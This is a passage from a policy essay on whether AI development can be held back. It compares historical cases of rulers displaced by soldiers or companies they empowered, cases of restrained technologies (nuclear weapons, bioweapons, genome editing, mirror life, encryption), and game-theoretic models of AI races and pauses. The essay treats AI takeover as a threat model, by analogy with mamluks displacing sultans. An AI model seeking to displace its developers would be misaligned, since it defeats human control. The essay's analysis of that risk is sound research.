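The argument's first step is false as a general claim about displaced societies. The Ayyubids assembled and trained the soldiers who displaced them. Bengal's rulers admitted the East India Company and gave it tax privileges, and Hawaii's king obtained the treaty that made his opponents rich. Some of these rulers had real opportunities to stop. Al-Kamil showed in 1230 that a sultan could break up a military household by confiscating its money, and before 1756 the nawabs were much stronger in Bengal than the Company was.

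Most of these societies passed up their chances because a nearer rival seemed more urgent. Al-Salih needed soldiers against his own relatives, Mir Jafar wanted the nawab's throne, and Tlaxcala wanted to be free of the Aztecs. Each saw its future displacer as useful against a rival, and for a while it was. Hawaii fits this pattern less well, since Kalākaua mainly wanted prosperity. In Japan, rivalry favored restraint, because shutting foreigners out weakened the shogun's competitors.

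This counts against the expectation that people who control the source of a threat will act on it. That control often made the newcomers attractive, since a ruler who could buy soldiers or grant privileges could hope to use the newcomers against somebody else. The people who gave warnings also sometimes identified the wrong danger. Al-Kamil worried about his son and dealt with him, but Egypt's rulers kept buying mamluks.

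### The problem with choosing cases

Like Kokotajlo's successful conquerors, these episodes are easy to find because they ended in a change of power or a famous escape from one. To estimate how often helping a strong newcomer is dangerous, a historian would have to start with every ruler who bought foreign soldiers or gave foreign merchants special rights, and count how many lost power as a result.

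Many groups that a society invited or created never displaced its rulers. Al-Kamil, the sultan of Egypt, bought mamluks, or slave soldiers. In 1227, when he suspected his late father's mamluks of favoring his brother, he arrested a group of their commanders, and he remained sultan until he died in 1238. Bengal admitted Dutch, French and Danish traders as well as the British, but only the British came to rule it. The Ottoman sultans kept the Janissaries, an infantry corps that began with enslaved boys, for more than four centuries. Janissaries deposed several sultans and murdered one in 1622, but they never replaced the dynasty, and in 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps.

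The surviving warnings are also a biased sample, because people who know how a story ended tend to remember whoever predicted it. Husam al-Din is said to have predicted that Turanshah would soon fall, but the report comes from his friend, the chronicler Ibn Wasil, who wrote after Turanshah's murder. The story of Alivardi's bees may also have been shaped by what happened just after he died. Contemporaries probably heard many other warnings that proved wrong and that nobody wrote down.

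Egypt is a hand-picked case, but it is enough to refute the claim that societies never invite or create those who displace them. We can't estimate the odds of an AI takeover from hand-picked cases, though, so citing Egypt and Bengal does not show that one is likely.

### What none of these rulers could do

Two large differences remain between these rulers and AI developers, who can shape a model and inspect it, however imperfectly. Al-Salih could choose which young men to buy, who trained them and whom to promote, but no sultan could design or inspect his recruits' minds.

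None of these rulers could have prevented the newcomers from existing, either. If al-Salih had stopped buying mamluks, the slave merchants could have sold the same men to his relatives. If Bengal had shut out the East India Company, the Company would still have had its ships and its base at Madras. Even the Tokugawa shoguns could only keep foreigners at a distance while other countries built steamships.

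A future AI system, by contrast, does not exist until somebody trains it. But a developer who declines to train one while others continue is in much the same position as a sultan who stops buying soldiers while his relatives keep buying them.

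## Dangerous or valuable technologies that were held back

Past refusals to build a technology are a closer precedent for AI than the decisions of sultans and nawabs. These refusals matter most if the people who refused gave up something they badly wanted, since it is easy to give up a technology of little use.

### Two searches for restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes companies that drop a product because it would lose money and people who hold back to save their own lives. A developer who stopped because AI might kill everyone would not quite fit, since they would also be protecting themselves. For developers who believe in that danger, AI should in that respect be easier to give up than the technologies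 in the project's cases.

The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up in each case.

- *Geoengineering.* Cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments that would have to come first.
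- *Nuclear power.* Countries that restricted it gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year.
- *Vaccine challenge trials.* In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Using them early in the COVID-19 pandemic might have saved 100,000 to a million lives, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from these cases that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists seem to have the most influence while a field is young. Regulators also have an incentive to err on the side of blocking a technology, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

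Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has searched more widely for such cases. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Many of his examples don't strictly meet that definition. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee canceled an early version of the internet.

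Maas had gathered about 160 candidate cases when he described the project on an online forum, and said that many needed much more analysis. The total is a poor measure of how often people refuse a technology because it is dangerous, since he finds treaties, public pressure or genuine concern about risks in only a few cases. He still thinks people have held back more often than one would expect from their interests, and more often than many of their contemporaries expected.

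### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes produces changes that the resulting person can pass on to descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Foong (2025) recounts in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that there was also a third embryo, that He spent three years in prison, and that China changed its law. He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research without the Chinese government's support.

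About 70 countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has repeated the experiment. But the prohibition is under more pressure than it was in 2018. According to Undark (2026), three startups were considering the technology in 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that one of them, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned trials in Honduras to avoid American rules.

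Bootstrap Bio and a second startup, Manhattan Genomics, have since closed. A news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict, so they are weak evidence that the rules work. By September 2026, Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie was running another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

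Three scientific and industry groups called in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), because of the new commercial efforts. Abstaining means giving up little at present. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives lack of medical need as one of its main reasons to wait, and most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Abstaining would mean giving up more if editing became a reliable way to have healthier or more able children. Grace thinks editing would already make countries more competitive, and finds it notable that hardly any of them pursue it despite having no explicit agreement to abstain.

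### Biological weapons

In 1969, President Nixon ended the American program to make biological weapons. The country had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and officials thought that germs were unpredictable on a battlefield and might become a cheap way for poorer countries to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. Nearly every country has joined.

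The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

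The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years designing inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. Heninger observes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no country openly has a biological weapons program today. This is an achievement, because governments evidently think admitting to one would harm them. But a large state broke the treaty for nearly two decades, and the other members had no reliable way to find out.

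### Nuclear weapons

The military value of nuclear weapons was clear after August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them now. Maas reports that governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

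Going without nuclear weapons could be dangerous. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though it never had full control of them, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Other countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had a promise of American protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on some of its allies not to build one.

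Governments have also restrained nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has never taken effect because the United States and several other countries have not ratified it. Most governments have still acted as if it were in force. In the quarter century after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test.

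The most powerful bomb ever exploded was tested in 1961, and Heninger thinks test bans probably helped keep later bombs from getting bigger. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Another possible explanation is that missiles became more accurate, since a country that can hit its target precisely has less use for an enormous bomb.

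The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Arms control agreements gave governments some control over how many countries had nuclear weapons and how fast the weapons developed, but did not prevent them from existing. Similar control over AI would be closer to controlling the pace of its development than to preventing it.

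### Mirror life

Every known organism makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science* and recommended that nobody build such an organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell herself but stopped after studying the risks. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed which work should be off limits. Few defended making a whole mirror bacterium, but some wanted to keep working on mirror versions of large molecules,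 which could become drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

The warning against creating mirror bacteria is an encouraging example of experts recognizing a threat before it exists and giving up their own project. But it is poor evidence that restraint lasts. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody would have expected one by 2026 even if every laboratory had ignored them. Researchers also give up little by abstaining, because they can make most of the useful molecules without a living mirror cell.

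Biologists also paused some of their own research in the 1970s, when some of them were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists realized that the altered bacteria might spread. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace recounts that researchers observed a moratorium even though many disliked it, then met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for each class of experiment. She guesses that slowing a technology is much easier before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it the next year.

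### Encryption in the 1990s

The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption failed. Officials worried that criminals and foreign governments would use software that scrambled messages too well for American agencies to read. They classified this software as a munition, so exporting it required a license. In 1993 they also proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let agencies with legal authorization obtain the key.

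Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. Barnett and colleagues cite the export controls on encryption as an example of failed restraint and say the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread online. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

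The controls hurt American software companies, which lost foreign sales to competitors, and businesses that needed secure payments. The government was also trying to contain something that already existed. Heninger argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing others from copying it, because copiers know that it works and can reuse the design.

### Five features compared

Holding back a technology should be easier when it has little military value, earns little money, is within reach of few actors, is hard to develop secretly, and alarms nearly everyone who understands it. The ratings below are rough, and a reasonable person could move several of them up or down one step.

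| | Military value | Profit | Able actors | Visibility of violations | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | Low | Low, but may rise | Many | Medium | High |
| Biological weapons | Medium | Low | Many | Low | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Dozens of states | High for tests, medium for programs | High |
| Mirror life | Low | Low | None yet | Low | High among specialists |
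| Strong encryption | High | High | Very many | Low | Low |
| Frontier AI | High | High | Few | Medium | Medium |

AI has high military value because armed forces already depend on it for some of their work. The Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, and a government would be unlikely to do that if it could easily replace Claude.

The rating for profit is even less favorable. AI Impacts pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that companies expect to keep much of the value that AI creates. AI companies also sell each model while they develop the next, and Maas observes that institutions have found it easier to abandon long, uncertain projects with nothing profitable to sell along the way.

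Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and Heninger notes that several stages of the chip supply chain depend on one or a few firms. Having so few actors favors restraint more than any other factor, but this advantage may not last, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it as easily as people copied PGP.

Violations would be moderately visible. Inspectors could find a large data center, but AI Impacts warns that it may be hard to tell whether the center is training a new AI or updating a search engine. Inspectors would need other ways to check what the chips were doing.

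AI rates only medium on agreement about the danger. Many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but they are much more divided about slowing down than biologists are about mirror bacteria. The biologists also raised the alarm before there was an industry to defend. Thousands of people have already built careers on AI, and AI Impacts doubts that researchers could now make the subject taboo the way climate scientists once did with geoengineering.

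AI therefore resembles encryption in its value to armies and businesses, and nuclear weapons in how few can make it. Encryption is the only other technology in the table with a high profit rating, and the only one that spread almost freely. This one case can't establish that profit was why it spread, since encryption also rated badly on nearly everything else. But in none of these cases did people prevent a technology that promised both military power and a great deal of money.

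### Whether people gave up anything valuable

Barnett and colleagues find this unsurprising, because they think restraint succeeds only where people have a good substitute or would have to wait a long time for the benefits. The United States could renounce biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and couples can test embryos instead of editing them. When Grace listed nuclear and biological weapons among the valuable technologies that people had slowed, she herself wondered whether they "just aren't useful".

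AI Impacts has a related doubt about its own cases. Faster vaccine trials might have gained the world trillions of dollars, but a drug company could not have collected most of that money. Someone deciding whether to break the rules would have weighed the company's own gain, which may have been fairly small, against the damage to its reputation. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

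On the other side, Maas argues that when a government drops a technology because of risk or moral concern, later observers tend to assume wrongly that it was never viable, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had been.

Holding back a technology can create reasons to keep holding it back. Like solar and wind power, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn. Nuclear power now looks too expensive in many places partly because companies built so few plants. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

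Forecasts made before a technology stalled can help settle the dispute, since hindsight could not have affected them. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. Heninger reports that the share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. The commission was promoting nuclear power and had an incentive to be optimistic, but its forecast is still evidence that Americans gave up something experts had expected to be very large. They could do so partly because they had coal and gas, as Barnett and colleagues say.

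Many countries built nuclear weapons, but most governments that explored the idea gave it up. This makes nuclear weapons a harder case for Barnett and colleagues, who use them to show that people cannot hold back a technology with no substitute. Some of the governments that gave up could rely on an ally's bomb instead, which was a substitute of a kind. The United States offered that protection partly to keep its allies from building their own bombs. Incentives were powerful in these cases, but one government could deliberately reduce what another would lose by abstaining.

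Barnett and colleagues have the better argument about prevention, since nobody has produced a clear example of everyone refusing a technology that offered quick and overwhelming advantages. But Maas is right that the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because if people refused a technology early, they would never have seen its advantages.

### How much the cases can support

Both collections began with technologies that people held back, so they cannot show how often attempts to hold back a technology succeed. Kokotajlo's list of conquerors has a similar limitation. The collections probably also miss many abandoned ideas, which leave few records. Secret programs can have the opposite effect, making a country seem to have given up a technology when it has not. In 1975, for example, a researcher might well have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological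 weapons.

These cases refute the claim that people never refuse a useful technology. An essay in Quillette (2026) makes the more careful claim that no system of regulation has ever completely contained a powerful one. This is roughly true, but partial containment has still been very useful, since a world with nine nuclear-armed countries is safer than one with 30.

Most of the global pauses Heninger found have lasted about 50 years. He considers them useful evidence about a pause of a century and much weaker evidence about a pause of a thousand years. Fifty years would be more than enough for people who want a few more years or decades to make AI safe.

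Efforts to hold back AI may have less room for error than earlier efforts did. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built, so two nuclear power plants were about twice as worrying as one. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment put a few children at risk, and the world has so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a ban that failed even once might be no better than no ban.

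## Whether competition removes the choice

A single careless developer could make its rivals' restraint pointless. Dafoe's account of competition explains how rivals can push one another into a technology that none of them wants. But some developers would race whatever their rivals did, while others would gladly stop if they expected their rivals to stop too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these situations.

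### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 0.3 probability of disaster.

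A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, these effects balance. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Greater enmity (e) lowers safety because it makes losing worse. Extra teams lower it because each is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by reducing safety. A higher μ raises it because larger differences in capability leave less to gain from taking risks.

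The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race to build AI is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot to winning. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

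In this model, when every team's capability is public, the leader uses its whole lead for safety. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, which measures how much it minds losing to its rival. A team that is 0.4 ahead of a rival it hates (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), it would choose 0.8.

The model is more pessimistic than it might be because it assumes that teams set their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another, that no team can decline to build, and that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. The last assumption is hard to accept if the disaster could kill everyone, including the people who would otherwise only have lost the race.

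### An invented game with two developers

A simpler game, with invented numbers, shows what happens when a disaster can be much worse than losing. Two developers each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. A disaster subtracts D from each developer's result, whoever causes it. Its probability is 20 percent if one developer races and 25 percent if both do, so each loses 0.2D or 0.25D on average. The table gives one developer's average result.

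| | D = 10 | D = 40 | D = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races and the rival holds | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| It holds and the rival races | 0 | −6 | −14 |
| Both race | 2.5 | −5 | −15 |

At D = 10, a developer does better by racing whatever the rival does. Racing yields 8 rather than 6 if the rival holds, and 2.5 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 2.5, although each would get 6 if both held. A believable promise from the rival to hold would not help, because the developer would still do better by racing.

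At D = 40, the two developers are in an assurance game, in which each does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds, holding yields 6 and racing yields 2. If the rival races, holding yields −6 and racing yields −5. Holding has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival will hold is above 0.2.

The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at D = 20. Just above that, a developer does better by holding only if it is quite confident that its rival will hold too, about 64 percent at D = 25. The confidence it needs falls as D rises to 60, and above that holding is better even if the rival is certain to race.

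The rewards for winning and the penalties for losing are the same in every column, so competition alone does not decide what the developers do. Their beliefs about how bad and how likely a disaster would be matter just as much. A developer who thought the chances of disaster were a tenth as high would treat D = 40 like D = 4, and race. Beliefs about the rival's beliefs matter too. Suppose one developer thinks D is 40 but is sure that its rival thinks D is 10. It expects the rival to race, so it races as well, even though it would rather both held.

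Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about races that have already begun. Changing one number in the invented game illustrates the reasoning. If a second racer added no danger, the chance of disaster would be 20 percent whether one developer raced or both did. A developer facing a racing rival would then get 2 − 0.2D by holding and 5 − 0.2D by racing. Racing would be better by 3 however terrible the disaster was, because the expected loss from disaster, 0.2D, would be the same either way. Tan concludes that neither greater danger nor smaller disasters will stop such a race.

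The conclusion depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the original game it adds only five percentage points, which is enough to make holding the better choice when D is above 60. One of the most important things to find out is therefore how much danger a second developer would add to a real race.

Tan also suggests sharing the prize as a remedy. Suppose the developers agreed in advance that a lone racer would give 2 of its 10 units to the other. Racing would then always be better only below D = 10, and holding would always be better above D = 20 instead of 60. Sharing would reduce what a developer loses by holding, much as American protection reduced what allies lost by giving up nuclear weapons.

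### Leaders, followers and hidden progress

Real competitors are rarely evenly matched, and they can watch each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of them ahead, that can either pause or race toward superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear losing control of AI enough, and both race if they fear it less than the rival's victory. The temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly even. Between these extremes, both may want a joint pause but need to trust each other to get one. The leader may also pause out of fear while the other state races on because it sees its only chance to overtake.

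*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits. Each chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed and slower pace. Once the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

The firms' behavior depends on how the risk compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development, α is how strongly a firm's progress raises its own profit, and β is how strongly it lowers its rival's. Below the lower threshold, firms cannot sustain pacing. Above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless is not. Between them, both are equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This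 middle range is wider when a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit more.

When firms pace in this model, the leader may pause while the other firm catches up, and then both advance as fast as safety research does. But a leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting. So two firms that could have paced from the start may be unable to later.

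Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics, so we cannot tell from the model which range real companies are in. The model does show that firms need not be altruistic to slow down. They would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

Secrecy makes pacing harder here, because the longer a firm can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' finding seems to be the opposite because their teams could use information only to judge how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to hold back when a rival does.

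Openness can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can stop only once and suspect that their rival might never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Making it easier to see whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

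### Which game the companies are in

Connor Martin, who until recently worked on national security reviews at the US Treasury, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI companies seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in an assurance game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each company would keep going even if it knew the other would slow down.

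In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so" and that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

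Such statements are weak evidence, because an executive loses nothing by making them. Investors may also see a different game than executives do. Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown. A shareholder who thinks D is small wants the company to race regardless of what its rivals do.

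Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. Anthropic gave something up by delaying pre-training for six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks more highly of another Anthropic experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones. He estimates that if the company kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A suspicious rival would learn little from either step about whether Anthropic would give up a large advantage.

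### How far ahead the United States is

For governments, much of the argument depends on how far the United States is ahead of China. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Other estimates are similar. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts the gap at three to 12 months and says China is catching up fast. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, still-developing Chinese chips, and an American crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a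 stronger one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at only about 3 percent. That figure is hard to compare with the others because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

These estimates are also less relevant to a pause than they look. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways of measuring a gap. The usual measure is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The other is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Anyone considering a unilateral pause needs the second figure, which is a forecast and much less certain.

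The gap could be longer than seven months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A developer with so much less compute may need more time to make the same progress. The gap could also be shorter, because developers who are behind can copy those ahead. Public tests add uncertainty because they leave out unreleased models.

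### The case against stopping alone

Suppose the United States leads China by about seven months and making superintelligence safe will take years. If the United States paused long enough to do the safety work, China would overtake it, and the pause would change who built superintelligence without preventing it. China might take fewer precautions, and the Americans would have lost their influence over how China used the technology.

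People who make this argument think the loser would lose a great deal. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the leading country could automate research and factories. He predicted that within a decade at most its economy would become far larger than its rivals', and that it could build drones and missile interceptors in numbers they could not match. Anthropic argues in a paper on 2028 that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules for AI, and that their main task is to avoid wasting their advantage in compute. Amodei also worries about authoritarian states building AI first.

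China's plans give the argument some support. Soon after a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite this as a typical objection to a moratorium. Their model also includes the outcome the institute fears, in which a cautious leader pauses and the follower goes ahead.

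This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country when there is no prospect that the other will pause too. It does not show that the United States must go as fast as it can, and it relies on the claim that China would keep racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists that claim among four assumptions behind the view that a government should make reaching artificial general intelligence its top priority. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that limited resources and Beijing's policies have led Chinese developers to race in other areas of AI as well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology executives promoted the story that the country is in a race it has to win, which suited their own interests. The executives could still be right about China, but politicians have reason to look for better evidence than their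 word.

### Spending a lead

The leader in an AI race can give up part of its lead to be careful and still stay ahead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China and put the cost of the safety rules then under discussion at perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that is even roughly right, ordinary safety rules cannot decide the race.

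Stronger measures cause longer delays. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The United States could probably stay ahead despite that delay if it had a seven-month lead, but it might not if its lead were only four months.

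Slowing the leader may also slow the follower. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less valuable algorithms to steal. Each month of American delay would then shorten the lead by less than a month. This also affects Tan's argument, because if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, American racing speeds up both countries and adds much more to the total danger than it would if each side worked alone.

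Grace offers a different reply, that winning is worthless if it brings the same disaster as losing. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that both governments should prefer joint restraint to victory. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. The race could do harm even if nobody finished it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

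This reply is effective against anyone who wants to win for the sake of winning, but less so against someone who expects the rival to race regardless, because the best response to a racing rival in an assurance game is still to race. Like Grace's argument, it is also weak against people who think their own side could probably control the AI it built.

### Pause, negotiate, and resume only if talks fail

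The AI Futures Project's plan accounts for both the danger of AI and competition from China. The United States would pause AI development and negotiate with China. Lifland argues that the pause would buy time and show China that the Americans were serious. They would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then use various means to slow China down.

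The order matters because China cannot easily tell a sincere offer from a trick. In an assurance game, each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. A visible American pause that required sacrifice could raise China's confidence, and China's doubt might be the only obstacle to restraint. The Americans could also reverse the pause, so they would not be risking everything on China's response.

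An example in Fudenberg and Koh's paper suggests how much a leader might lose by slowing down first. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the firm races too and ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed, a loss of about 1.5 percent. If the rival also slows to the speed of safety research, their formulas give the firm about 0.370, a gain of about 7 percent. On these numbers, slowing down is worth trying if the chance that the rival will do the same is above roughly 17 percent. Fudenberg and Koh made up the inputs, and a government that feared conquest would count the loss of a lead much more heavily than a firm that only lost some profit. But the example shows that a leader can sensibly slow down first without being sure that its rival will follow.

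Foreign-policy analysts have raised several objections to a pause. Martin thinks an indefinite pause is impractical because people in the industry believe that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented. He says they hope to pace development instead. This objection applies to stopping forever, but the AI Futures Project wants to stop only long enough to negotiate. Martin also warns that AI spending could reach 2.5 percent of American output in 2027, so decisions that hurt AI companies would probably affect the whole economy. A president might find that harder to accept than any risk from China.

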